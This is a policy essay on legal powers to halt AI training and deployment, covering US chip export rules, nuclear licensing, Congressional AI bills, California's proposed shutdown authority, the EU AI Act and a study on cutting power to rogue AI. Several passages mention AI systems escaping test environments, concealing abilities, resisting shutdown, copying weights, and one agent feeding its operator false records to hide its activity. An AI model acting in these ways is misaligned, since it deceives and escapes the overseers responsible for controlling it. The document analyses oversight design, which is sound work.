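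Evidence probably mattered more when the government extended licensing again. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries' data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as a result. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for most chip shipments to those four countries and Brazil.

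Politics affected the timing here too. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal had drawn attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

In one respect the new rule is stricter than the one it replaced. Its threshold equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule had let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to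 obtain a licence to continue. WilmerHale also doubts that Commerce has the authority for all of this, since the department had supported a bill to extend the law to remote access.

In between, the administration drafted a much wider scheme that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. It withdrew the proposal in March 2026, according to Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. Shortly before, Commerce had called the Diffusion Rule "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous" and promised not to return to it. Within two years, the government had adopted worldwide chip licensing, renounced it, drafted its own version, dropped that and imposed a narrower one. These reversals were quick partly because Commerce can change export rules without Congress and the Diffusion Rule never had licence holders to defend it.

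### Licensing nuclear reactors

American nuclear licensing has lasted since the 1950s. In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna called for an AI regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a federal licence to build or operate a commercial reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975 from an agency that had also promoted nuclear power. An applicant submits a safety analysis and an environmental report. NRC staff check that the application is complete, send rounds of questions and write their own safety and environmental assessments. An independent committee of experts reviews the safety questions, members of the public can contest the application before a panel of judges, and the commissioners decide. Originally, a company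 needed a permit to build and a separate licence to operate, so it could finish a reactor and then not be allowed to run it. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for both together.

| Project | Application | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | March 2008 | Approved, February 2012 | Operating since 2023 and 2024 |
| Summer 2 and 3, South Carolina | March 2008 | Approved, March 2012 | Owners stopped construction in 2017 |
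| NuScale's small reactor design | December 2016 | Certified, January 2023 | First planned plant cancelled in 2023 |
| Oklo's small reactor, Idaho | March 2020 | Denied, January 2022 | Not built |

The NRC denied Oklo's application for lack of information but left the company free to apply again. Such refusals are rare. Cost and delay discourage far more projects. NuScale has said it spent over $500 million on its application.

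When the NRC does refuse a licence outright, the applicant can appeal. In January 1984 a licensing board denied an operating licence to Byron, a nearly finished nuclear plant in Illinois, because it doubted the quality of the contractors' work. The owner appealed, further inspections followed, and Byron had its licence by the end of October. The error was unusually easy to see because a reactor worth billions of dollars was standing idle.

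Licensing explains only part of the decline in US reactor construction. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 blames the NRC, citing 133 completed reactors whose construction the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, and only two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. But electricity demand had grown by about 7 per cent a year until 1973, after which growth slowed sharply while interest rates rose. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Many of these cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979.

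Regulation did raise costs. After the accident the NRC ordered changes to plants already under construction, and builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes most of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to engineering, supervision and other indirect costs. Stricter safety rules caused some of that increase, and falling productivity on building sites also contributed.

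The shortage of new reactors since 2012 is harder to blame on refused licences. By 2018 the NRC had approved 14 large reactors, but companies have finished only two, both at Vogtle, for more than twice their original budget. Cheap natural gas made most of the others unattractive. A defender of the executive order could answer that strict rules made every design expensive before anyone applied, and that a count of approvals leaves out the companies that never applied. That is plausible, but licensing makes such claims almost impossible to test.

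Long inactivity made the decline difficult to reverse. By the time the NRC approved Vogtle, American companies had hardly any recent experience of building reactors, and the lost skills contributed to the delays. The Tennessee Valley Authority stopped work on another reactor, Watts Bar 2, in 1985, resumed in 2007 and finished in 2016. It could still use the half-built reactor after the pause, much as a developer could return to a saved checkpoint, but it no longer had the original workforce.

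Congress eventually passed reforms in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the Senate approved by 88 votes to 2. The act cut the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for their own reviews, and told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also set a target of 25 months for final decisions on some reactors at existing sites. Trump's order went further by demanding decisions on new reactors within 18 months. It would also limit the fees the NRC could charge for a review, so the agency rather than the applicant would pay for some of the delay. Critics fear that pressure from the White House will weaken safety reviews and the commission's independence.

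Deciding applications within 18 months would be an achievement for reactors but far too slow for AI. A reactor design can stay in use for decades, whereas developers release a new frontier model every few months, so an application could be several generations out of date before the regulator decided. American drug law has a more suitable rule, which lets a company start a clinical trial 30 days after filing its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration stops it. The same rule for AI training would protect developers from delays at an understaffed agency, but a dangerous run could start because the agency had not reviewed the plans in time.

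### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2023, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a framework with a full licensing regime for advanced AI. The bill they later introduced, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is less demanding. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. This requirement would protect developers from a sudden expansion of the programme, but it would also prevent officials from raising an outdated threshold by themselves.

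Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the Secretary requested, which could include their code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered system without meeting these duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. In the earlier example of a halted run, idle processors cost $4.8 million a day, so a developer that faced only the minimum fine might prefer to pay it and carry on.

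Under the bill, officials would test a model and give the developer a report on its risks. No one would have to approve the model, and a bad report would not by itself prevent its release. A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to begin a training run, but the prohibition applies only to deployment. The bill would therefore set a condition for entering the market rather than license training.

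The bill could still work like a licence in practice. It sets no deadline for completing a test and no limit on how often the Secretary can ask for more material, and a developer cannot deploy until it has answered. The bill also has no appeal procedure of its own, so a company that disputed a request would have to rely on general administrative law. The Secretary would have 90 days to set up the programme, but the bill does not delay the prohibition to match. On a strict reading, it would block every covered release until the programme existed.

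The programme would also look for a very broad range of incidents. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system acts against its instructions, which ordinary models often do. If Congress later made the test results grounds for refusal, this definition would produce many false alarms.

The bill's best feature is that it would have the government gather evidence before choosing a permanent regime. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and then update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The sunset clause mentions only the programme, so the separate ban on deployment would stay in place, though a duty to join a programme that no longer existed would presumably have no force.

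In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action on Hawley and Blumenthal's AI bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. A wider draft published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office includes sections with matching titles. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill in September, after the Hugging Face breach. If the Senate and House do not pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

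### Later bills

Most later proposals also stop short of licensing training. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would set up a framework for testing models before deployment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to assess AI companies (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Licensing assessors could ease the government's shortage of expertise, but assessors who depend on AI companies for business may hesitate to fail them.

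The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, comes closest to a training licence. Besides the permanent ban, it would require a federal charter for any company building advanced AI and federal approval before each release, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The charter would license the company rather than individual training runs. Regulators would have full access to the company's systems, staff and facilities.

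The bill would also pause development of the most powerful systems. Sanders and Casar explain in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Like the 2014 gain-of-function pause, it would end when officials completed a task, regardless of what they had learned about the danger. A president could prolong the pause by leaving the regulator's posts empty, and Congress could do so by refusing to fund the regulator.

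Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction. Destroying the technology would take away the one asset a company keeps during an ordinary halt. If a court later ruled that the government was wrong, it could restore the charter, but the company would have to retrain its models from scratch.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in the Republican Congress. The bill's chances may improve in January, when Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Trump has resisted sweeping federal oversight of AI, and those majorities are too small to override a veto.

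## Emergency shutdown powers in California, Congress and the European Union

A licensing law would make every developer wait for approval. Some lawmakers would rather let developers build and release models freely, and give officials the power to stop a model in an emergency. The European Commission has had a slow version of this power since August 2026. California's government recommended a much faster one in November, and a bill in the US Congress would create another. All three apply mainly to models already in use, and they differ in how much they cover training.

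### What California's officials recommended

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 September 2026, after the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. It gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law, including a kill switch that independent organisations would test continually.

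The state's Government Operations Agency replied with a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main proposals. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing from training through to deployment, and gain authority to order an immediate shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

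Each developer would have to prepare a tested plan for shutting down its own models. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the proposals, says developers would also have to look for ways the shutdown might fail, such as the model resisting it or copying its weights elsewhere. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the state would intervene only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, when the company could not or would not contain the danger.

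UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, describes what would happen next:

- Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model.
- They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.
- The order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction.
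- Officials would rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed.
- The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

Unlike the June order against Anthropic, this procedure includes an inquiry and a condition for lifting the measure. Its duty to use the least restrictive measure might also have spared Mythos 5.

The condition for lifting an order is hard to apply. A model that is switched off poses no imminent danger, so a developer could argue that the order should end as soon as the model is shut down. Officials could reply that the danger would return if the model were restarted, in which case the order might never end unless someone repaired or retested the model. A bill could avoid this problem by requiring officials to decide whether the model would pose an imminent danger if restarted, and by assigning someone to assess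 this.

The law also needs to define the standard of evidence. If it required only credible evidence, officials could act sooner but would make more mistakes. They would depend heavily on independent evaluators, and the state does not have to publish application criteria for them until May 2027. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee who said auditors were under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the companies. The report suggests state officials could assign auditors to companies, which would weaken that pressure.

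An emergency power is of little use if officials learn about the emergency two weeks late. Under SB 53, the AI safety law California passed in 2025, developers have 15 days to report most critical incidents. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The report recommends cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. Wiblin adds that developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone.

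### How California could stop a training run

Al Bayan reports that developers and cloud providers would together prepare containment plans for stopping training, disabling AI agents and restricting access to models. If a model broke out of its test environment during training and the company failed to respond, the state could apparently order the run to stop.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also covers anyone who has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, so it can apply before the model is finished.

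The requirement of imminent danger still rules out most halts to training. Officials could stop a model that was attacking other computers, but probably not one that was behaving normally and might become dangerous in three months. In the terms used in the debate over the Iraq war, the shutdown power allows pre-emptive action against an imminent threat but not preventive action against one that might develop later.

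California could also restrict training through its courts. Under the recommendations, developers would have to prove to independent evaluators that they complied with the state's standards. If a developer could not, Wiblin reports, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of any further model development. For that developer, the condition would work much like a licence, but a judge would impose it after hearing the company and would rely on evidence about its conduct rather than a forecast about its next model.

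### The separate cap on automated AI research

The preventive part of the plan would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Developers would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could then cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

The report does not recommend a cap now. A campaign site, AI Special Session's *Newsom*, describes the proposal as standby authority, available once automated research creates a material risk of catastrophe. The campaign wants a cap immediately, because it may be too late once the danger is clear. The report's position would let the state consider new evidence before acting, although quarterly figures could be three months old when officials see them.

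A cap would waste less computing power than a halt. Suppose a developer has 100,000 processors and uses 30 per cent of them for automated research. If the state capped that share at 10 per cent, the developer would have to move 20,000 processors to other work, such as serving customers or running experiments designed by people, but none would have to sit idle. If the state later lifted the cap, the developer could move them back the same day.

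Lost research time could matter more. Wiblin says that once AI does essentially all of this research, progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast as it is now. If the figure is 10, a rival without a cap could make 30 months of progress at today's pace during a three-month cap. A Californian company could therefore lose its lead because of a mistaken cap, even though its computers kept running. Faster progress would also make a missed threat more dangerous, which strengthens the case for having a cap.

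A cap on the share of computing would also let automated research grow with the developer's fleet. At 10 per cent, the developer could use 10,000 processors for this research, or 20,000 if it doubled its fleet. A limit on the total amount of computing would prevent that, but more efficient models could still do more research on the same hardware. Wiblin adds that companies could relabel their research unless the law defined it carefully.

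The cap would also need its own rule for when to lift it. The condition for lifting shutdown orders would not fit, because the state would impose the cap for a material risk, which need not be imminent. A legal requirement that officials review the cap after each quarterly report could form part of a better rule.

### What the legislature can do from 7 December

None of this is law. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). That is unlikely because the new legislature meets on 7 December for an organising session of about two hours, then recesses until 4 January, the day Newsom leaves office.

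In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), legislative expert Chris Micheli said Newsom would have to call a special session and hope both houses convened in early December, which he considered unlikely. He expects the new legislature and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra to take up AI in January. Bills from the session that ended on 30 November do not carry over, so lawmakers have to introduce new ones.

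Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported that Newsom plans an executive order letting agencies prepare to implement new AI rules before the legislature acts. Agencies could use the time to write procedures for issuing and lifting a shutdown order. NIH lacked this kind of preparation when it needed to revise its 1976 guidelines on genetic engineering. California agencies would still need a statute before they could use the proposed shutdown power.

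The date on which that statute took effect would depend on how the legislature passed it:

| Route | Votes needed | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill in 2027 | Simple majority | January 2028 |
| Urgency bill | Two-thirds of each house | On signature |
| Special session | Simple majority | About three months after the session ends |

Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, but Wiblin expects the higher requirement to make the strongest rules harder to pass. When Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned the shutdown authority, safety standards, independent verification and incident reporting, but not the cap, which is the only part of the plan designed for dangers that are not yet imminent.

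### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary would not need their agreement.

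Under the House bill, the government could act only after a "covered incident". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) lists loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms* adds a model's attempts to conceal its abilities or evade a shutdown order. The government could therefore sometimes act before anyone was hurt, but not on a prediction alone.

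The bill is poorly suited to stopping training. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes a power over deployed models, and a model that has not yet earned money would not meet the $500 million revenue test. Incidents during structured testing would generally not count. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the Hugging Face breach, which helped prompt the bill, might not have qualified because it began in an internal evaluation.

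The testing exception makes sense because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and they might test less if every bad result could lead to a federal shutdown. But an exception based on where an incident began is too broad, because it would also cover an agent that leaves the test and attacks another company. Congress could instead exempt only incidents whose effects stayed inside the test environment.

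A developer that ignored an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company at the revenue threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, and if an order cut off most of that, paying the penalty would be cheaper than obeying. The government would then need a court injunction to enforce the order.

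Developers would also have to preserve a model's weights and operating records after an incident, which would help investigators and make a mistaken shutdown much easier to reverse. The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar, by contrast, could require a company to surrender its technology for destruction.

Unless Congress wrote a special procedure into the bill, a developer could probably use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a court to suspend or cancel an order, which Anthropic largely could not do in June. But courts often defer to the executive on national security. If the final law set no expiry date for orders, an order would last until a court or the secretary ended it.

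The closest federal alternative is the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft that would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halt orders. The AI Kill Switch Act, like Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, lapses when the present Congress ends. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that overriding a presidential veto is much less likely. He mentions signs that kill switches might attract unusually broad bipartisan support.

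### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union already has the power to take AI models off the market. The AI Act gives the European Commission sole responsibility for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, and these enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company comply with its legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores a request can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

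The Commission would normally work towards such a measure in stages, through its AI Office:

1. The office asks the company for documents and information. An alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists can prompt this.
2. If the documents are insufficient, or the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or to its source code.
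3. The office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.
4. The Commission gives the company at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, and states its reasons if it goes ahead.

The Commission can skip the advance hearing in urgent cases, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. These hearing rules come from the EU's general law on product safety enforcement, which the AI Act applies to model developers with any necessary adaptations. They are unusually good for correcting mistakes because the Commission must review an urgent measure even if the company does not go to court.

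It is less clear what the Commission must find before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a model. The Commission can demand steps to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU. Article 93 does not repeat that condition for the other three measures, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires official action to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for these more drastic measures, but the text leaves room for dispute.

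A company would usually have about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a measure. The measure would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. To win a suspension, the company would have to show a plausible case and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm, and the court would weigh that harm against the public interest. EU judges rarely accept financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A large developer might therefore remain under the measure for more than a year before a judgment, while its European customers moved to a rival's model.

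Article 93 sets no time limit on a measure and does not require the Commission to lift one on any particular finding. The Commission could withdraw a measure if the evidence changed, but the company would have to persuade it to.

The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model does not cover one still being trained for the first time. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model repeats that exclusion. These measures also make sense only for a product that people can obtain. A company might develop a dangerous model and use it internally for months, and the Commission would have nothing to withdraw.

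It is less clear whether the Commission could pause further training of a released model. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as use. Under Commission guidance from 2025, a model's life begins with its main training run and includes the developer's later training of the same model. The Commission could argue that pausing a risky round of reinforcement learning is necessary to reduce the risk. A developer could answer that the legislature deliberately left development alone, and that the Commission should restrict the updated model when it is released.

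The Commission also has to learn about a problem before it can act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for reading the reporting rules according to their purpose, so that incidents like the Hugging Face breach are reported. OpenAI did not report a separate incident at RubyGems in May 2026, and LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

The three powers differ most in their speed and in what would end an order:

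| | California recommendations | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Not yet law | Bill in the House | In force |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control, if the developer does not contain it | Loss of control, concealment, evasion of a shutdown, or serious harm | Breach of duties, systemic risk, or a restriction that is necessary and appropriate |
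| Scope | Frontier models, with training covered by containment plans | Deployed models from the largest developers | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Duration | Until the imminent danger passes | No fixed term reported | No fixed term |
| Burden of proof | State needs compelling evidence, and the developer must justify an injunction | Developer must show that the order is unlawful, under general law | Commission must give reasons, and the developer must justify suspension |
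| Reviewer | State court, after the order takes effect | Federal court, under general law | EU General Court, then the Court of Justice |
| Lifting rule | Officials rescind the order when the danger has passed | None reported | None |

Of the three emergency shutdown powers, only California's has a known condition for being lifted. It still has no fixed end date and requires no legislative vote, though the Cato Institute wants both for state AI emergencies.

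### Why cutting the electricity would be slow

All these orders work only if a company can carry them out. If nobody can switch a model off through its software, officials might try to cut the power to the computers that run it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law.

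They treat it as the last of six responses, since it is the least precise and the most costly:

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the business using the model | The system hides its activity |
| Disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
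| Close the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or cannot be reached |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | They miss one of its connections |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system moves abroad |

In the study's example, a medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts money from them. It also feeds the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer cannot stop the agent because its contract gives it no control over the adapted version or the hardware. An order under a law aimed only at frontier developers could therefore go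 to a company that is unable to carry it out.

To shut down an AI agent, officials would first have to find the building where it was running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could run in many more places, which are smaller and less conspicuous. Even if officials found the building, cutting its grid connection might achieve little. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. Officials would also face several legal uncertainties and, if private companies did not cooperate, would realistically have to go through the courts.

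Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is the wrong way to stop an agent that can copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order. It would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on known hardware. In a civilisational emergency, they expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who may order a shutdown and neglecting how to carry it out. California's recommendations, published three weeks later, partly address this by requiring tested containment plans and involving cloud providers. But Al Bayan reports that the state's experts acknowledge that it would be hard to disable models already running on independent servers.

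The study covers running models rather than training them. A frontier training run should be easier to stop, because it needs a very large data centre and the developer knows where it is. A sudden loss of power would usually destroy only the work since the last checkpoint. Officials would need to cut the power mainly if the developer refused to obey a shutdown order, and they would probably have time to go to court first.

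### Whether a judge should come first

The main objection to California's plan is that an order would take effect before a judge had seen it. Wiblin expects companies to argue that the shutdown power violates their right to due process, which generally entitles people to a hearing before the government takes something from them. Companies are also likely to argue that the law restricts free speech or regulates activity outside California.

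A later hearing may come too late to repair the damage. Customers can leave within days, and some may depend on the model for medical or security work. By then, the official who issued the order would also be inclined to defend it, as officials tend to do with their past decisions. If a judge had to approve the order first, the state would need to organise its evidence and explain why a narrower measure would not work. Commerce officials did not have to do this in June, when they gave Anthropic their evidence only verbally.

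Waiting for a court ruling could make a shutdown order useless. Suppose a real threat has a 2 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm in each hour the model runs. If a court takes two days to decide, the chance of harm before the ruling is 1 − 0.98^48, or about 62 per cent. A capable agent could also copy itself in that time, and notice of a hearing might warn whoever was misusing it.

American courts have long accepted this reasoning when the danger is urgent and a hearing follows. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed a city to seize food it considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a federal law that let inspectors immediately stop dangerous mining. A stop order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing. California's shutdown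 power would therefore probably survive a due process challenge if the state offered a prompt hearing, though AI models are harder for officials to judge than mines are for inspectors to examine.

The reply is also weaker if a judge can rule within hours. At the same 2 per cent hourly risk, a four-hour wait carries about an 8 per cent chance of harm. That may still be too high if the harm would be catastrophic, but it is far below 62 per cent. California could keep a judge on call and require officials to get the judge's approval before acting, unless they certified that even a few hours would be too long to wait.

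It could also require the state to seek a judge's approval after issuing an immediate order. As UA.News describes the plan, the order continues unless the developer obtains an injunction, so court delays favour the state. If the order instead expired after 72 hours without a judge's approval, officials would have a reason to present their evidence quickly. In the earlier example of a halted training run, three days of idle processors would cost $14.4 million, compared with up to $883 million for six months.

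This rule would suit a training halt especially well. A training run whose progress is saved loses little in three days, and no customers depend on it, so officials could stop it first and argue the case afterwards without doing much damage. A judge should review an order sooner if it turns off a model that hospitals use. The judge would also have better evidence in that case, because there would be a record of what the model had done. If a training run had not yet gone wrong, the two sides would mostly offer competing forecasts.

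## What the cases show about review and correction

A review can correct a mistaken halt only if new evidence reaches someone who must act on it. The table compares ten measures from the cases examined so far. It leaves out the shutdown powers in California, Congress and the European Union, which have no track record yet.

| Measure | Who could lift it | Evidence that arrived | How long it lasted | What ended it |
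|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | The scientists who called for it | Expert judgement, but no direct tests | About 7 months | Agreement on containment |
| NIH's strict rules for recombinant DNA, 1976 | NIH | Direct tests and years of safe experiments | About 5 years for most work | Evidence |
| Iran emergency, 1979 | The president, or Congress with enough votes to override a veto | Iran freed the hostages in 1981 | 47 years so far | Nothing yet |
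| Refusal of a licence for the Byron reactor, 1984 | The NRC, on appeal | Further inspections | About 9 months | Evidence |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | The US president until it began, then nobody | Searchers found no stockpiles | Irreversible | Nothing |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | The US government | Commissioned studies, but no direct test | 38 months | A new policy |
| Border emergency, 2019 | The president, or Congress with enough votes to override a veto | None that settled the dispute | Almost 2 years | A change of president |
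| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | The Commerce Department | Protests from allies and companies | About 4 months until Commerce announced its withdrawal, though formal rescission took 22; never enforced | A change of president |
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The Commerce Department | Tests of a repaired safeguard | 18 days | Repair and bargaining |
| OpenAI's second training pause, 2026 | OpenAI | Escape tests that exposed flaws | 11 days | Repairs that OpenAI judged sufficient |

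Evidence clearly ended two of the ten measures, the strict NIH rules and the refusal of Byron's licence. It also helped end OpenAI's pause and the order against Anthropic. In all four cases, somebody could test a narrow claim, such as whether bacteria carrying viral DNA infected mice or whether a known jailbreak still worked. Researchers could not safely run such a test during the gain-of-function pause, which ended when officials adopted a new policy.

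Evidence against the grounds for a measure had little effect when nobody had a duty to act on it. President Carter declared a national emergency after Americans were taken hostage in Iran in 1979. Iran freed them within 15 months, but the emergency is still in force. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors had undermined the claim that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons, but the invasion went ahead.

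The table can't show whether independent reviewers make better decisions than the officials who imposed a measure, because Byron is the only case in which somebody won a formal appeal. It is also weak evidence of how long a typical halt would last. The two shortest measures ended within three weeks, but in both cases a company was losing business or research time every day and its engineers knew which fault to fix, either of which could explain the speed. These are also well-known cases rather than a random sample.

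### What a review is worth

Invented numbers can illustrate when a halt does more good than harm. Suppose a training run has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100 and otherwise yields a benefit of 20. A review, including the delay, causes a loss of 2. It wrongly clears 20 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of harmless ones.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
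|---|---|---|
| Go ahead at once | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | 8 |
| Halt permanently | No benefit and no loss | 0 |
| Halt, review and follow the finding | 0.9 × 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 − 2 | 12.2 |
| Halt, learn nothing, then go ahead | 8 − 2 | 6 |

The review raises the value of the run from 8 to 14.2, before subtracting any losses the review causes, so it is worth doing if those losses are below 6.2. If the only loss is from delay, at 1 a month, officials have about six months to complete it.

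Economists call this gain of 6.2 a quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher in 1974. In the last row, nobody learns anything during the delay, so the halt loses 2 without any such gain.

Even this fairly accurate review makes many mistakes. Out of 1,000 such runs, it would block 80 dangerous ones and 90 harmless ones. Blocking all 170 is still right, because a run that fails the review has a 47 per cent chance of being dangerous, and with these losses and benefits the error threshold used for Iraq and for training halts is only about 17 per cent. But a developer whose run fails has a fair claim to a second, more thorough review.

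The calculation also assumes that officials follow the finding. Suppose instead that there is a chance u that the halt is never lifted, whatever the review finds, because officials miss deadlines or renew the order out of habit. The halt is then worth

14.2(1 − u) − 2.

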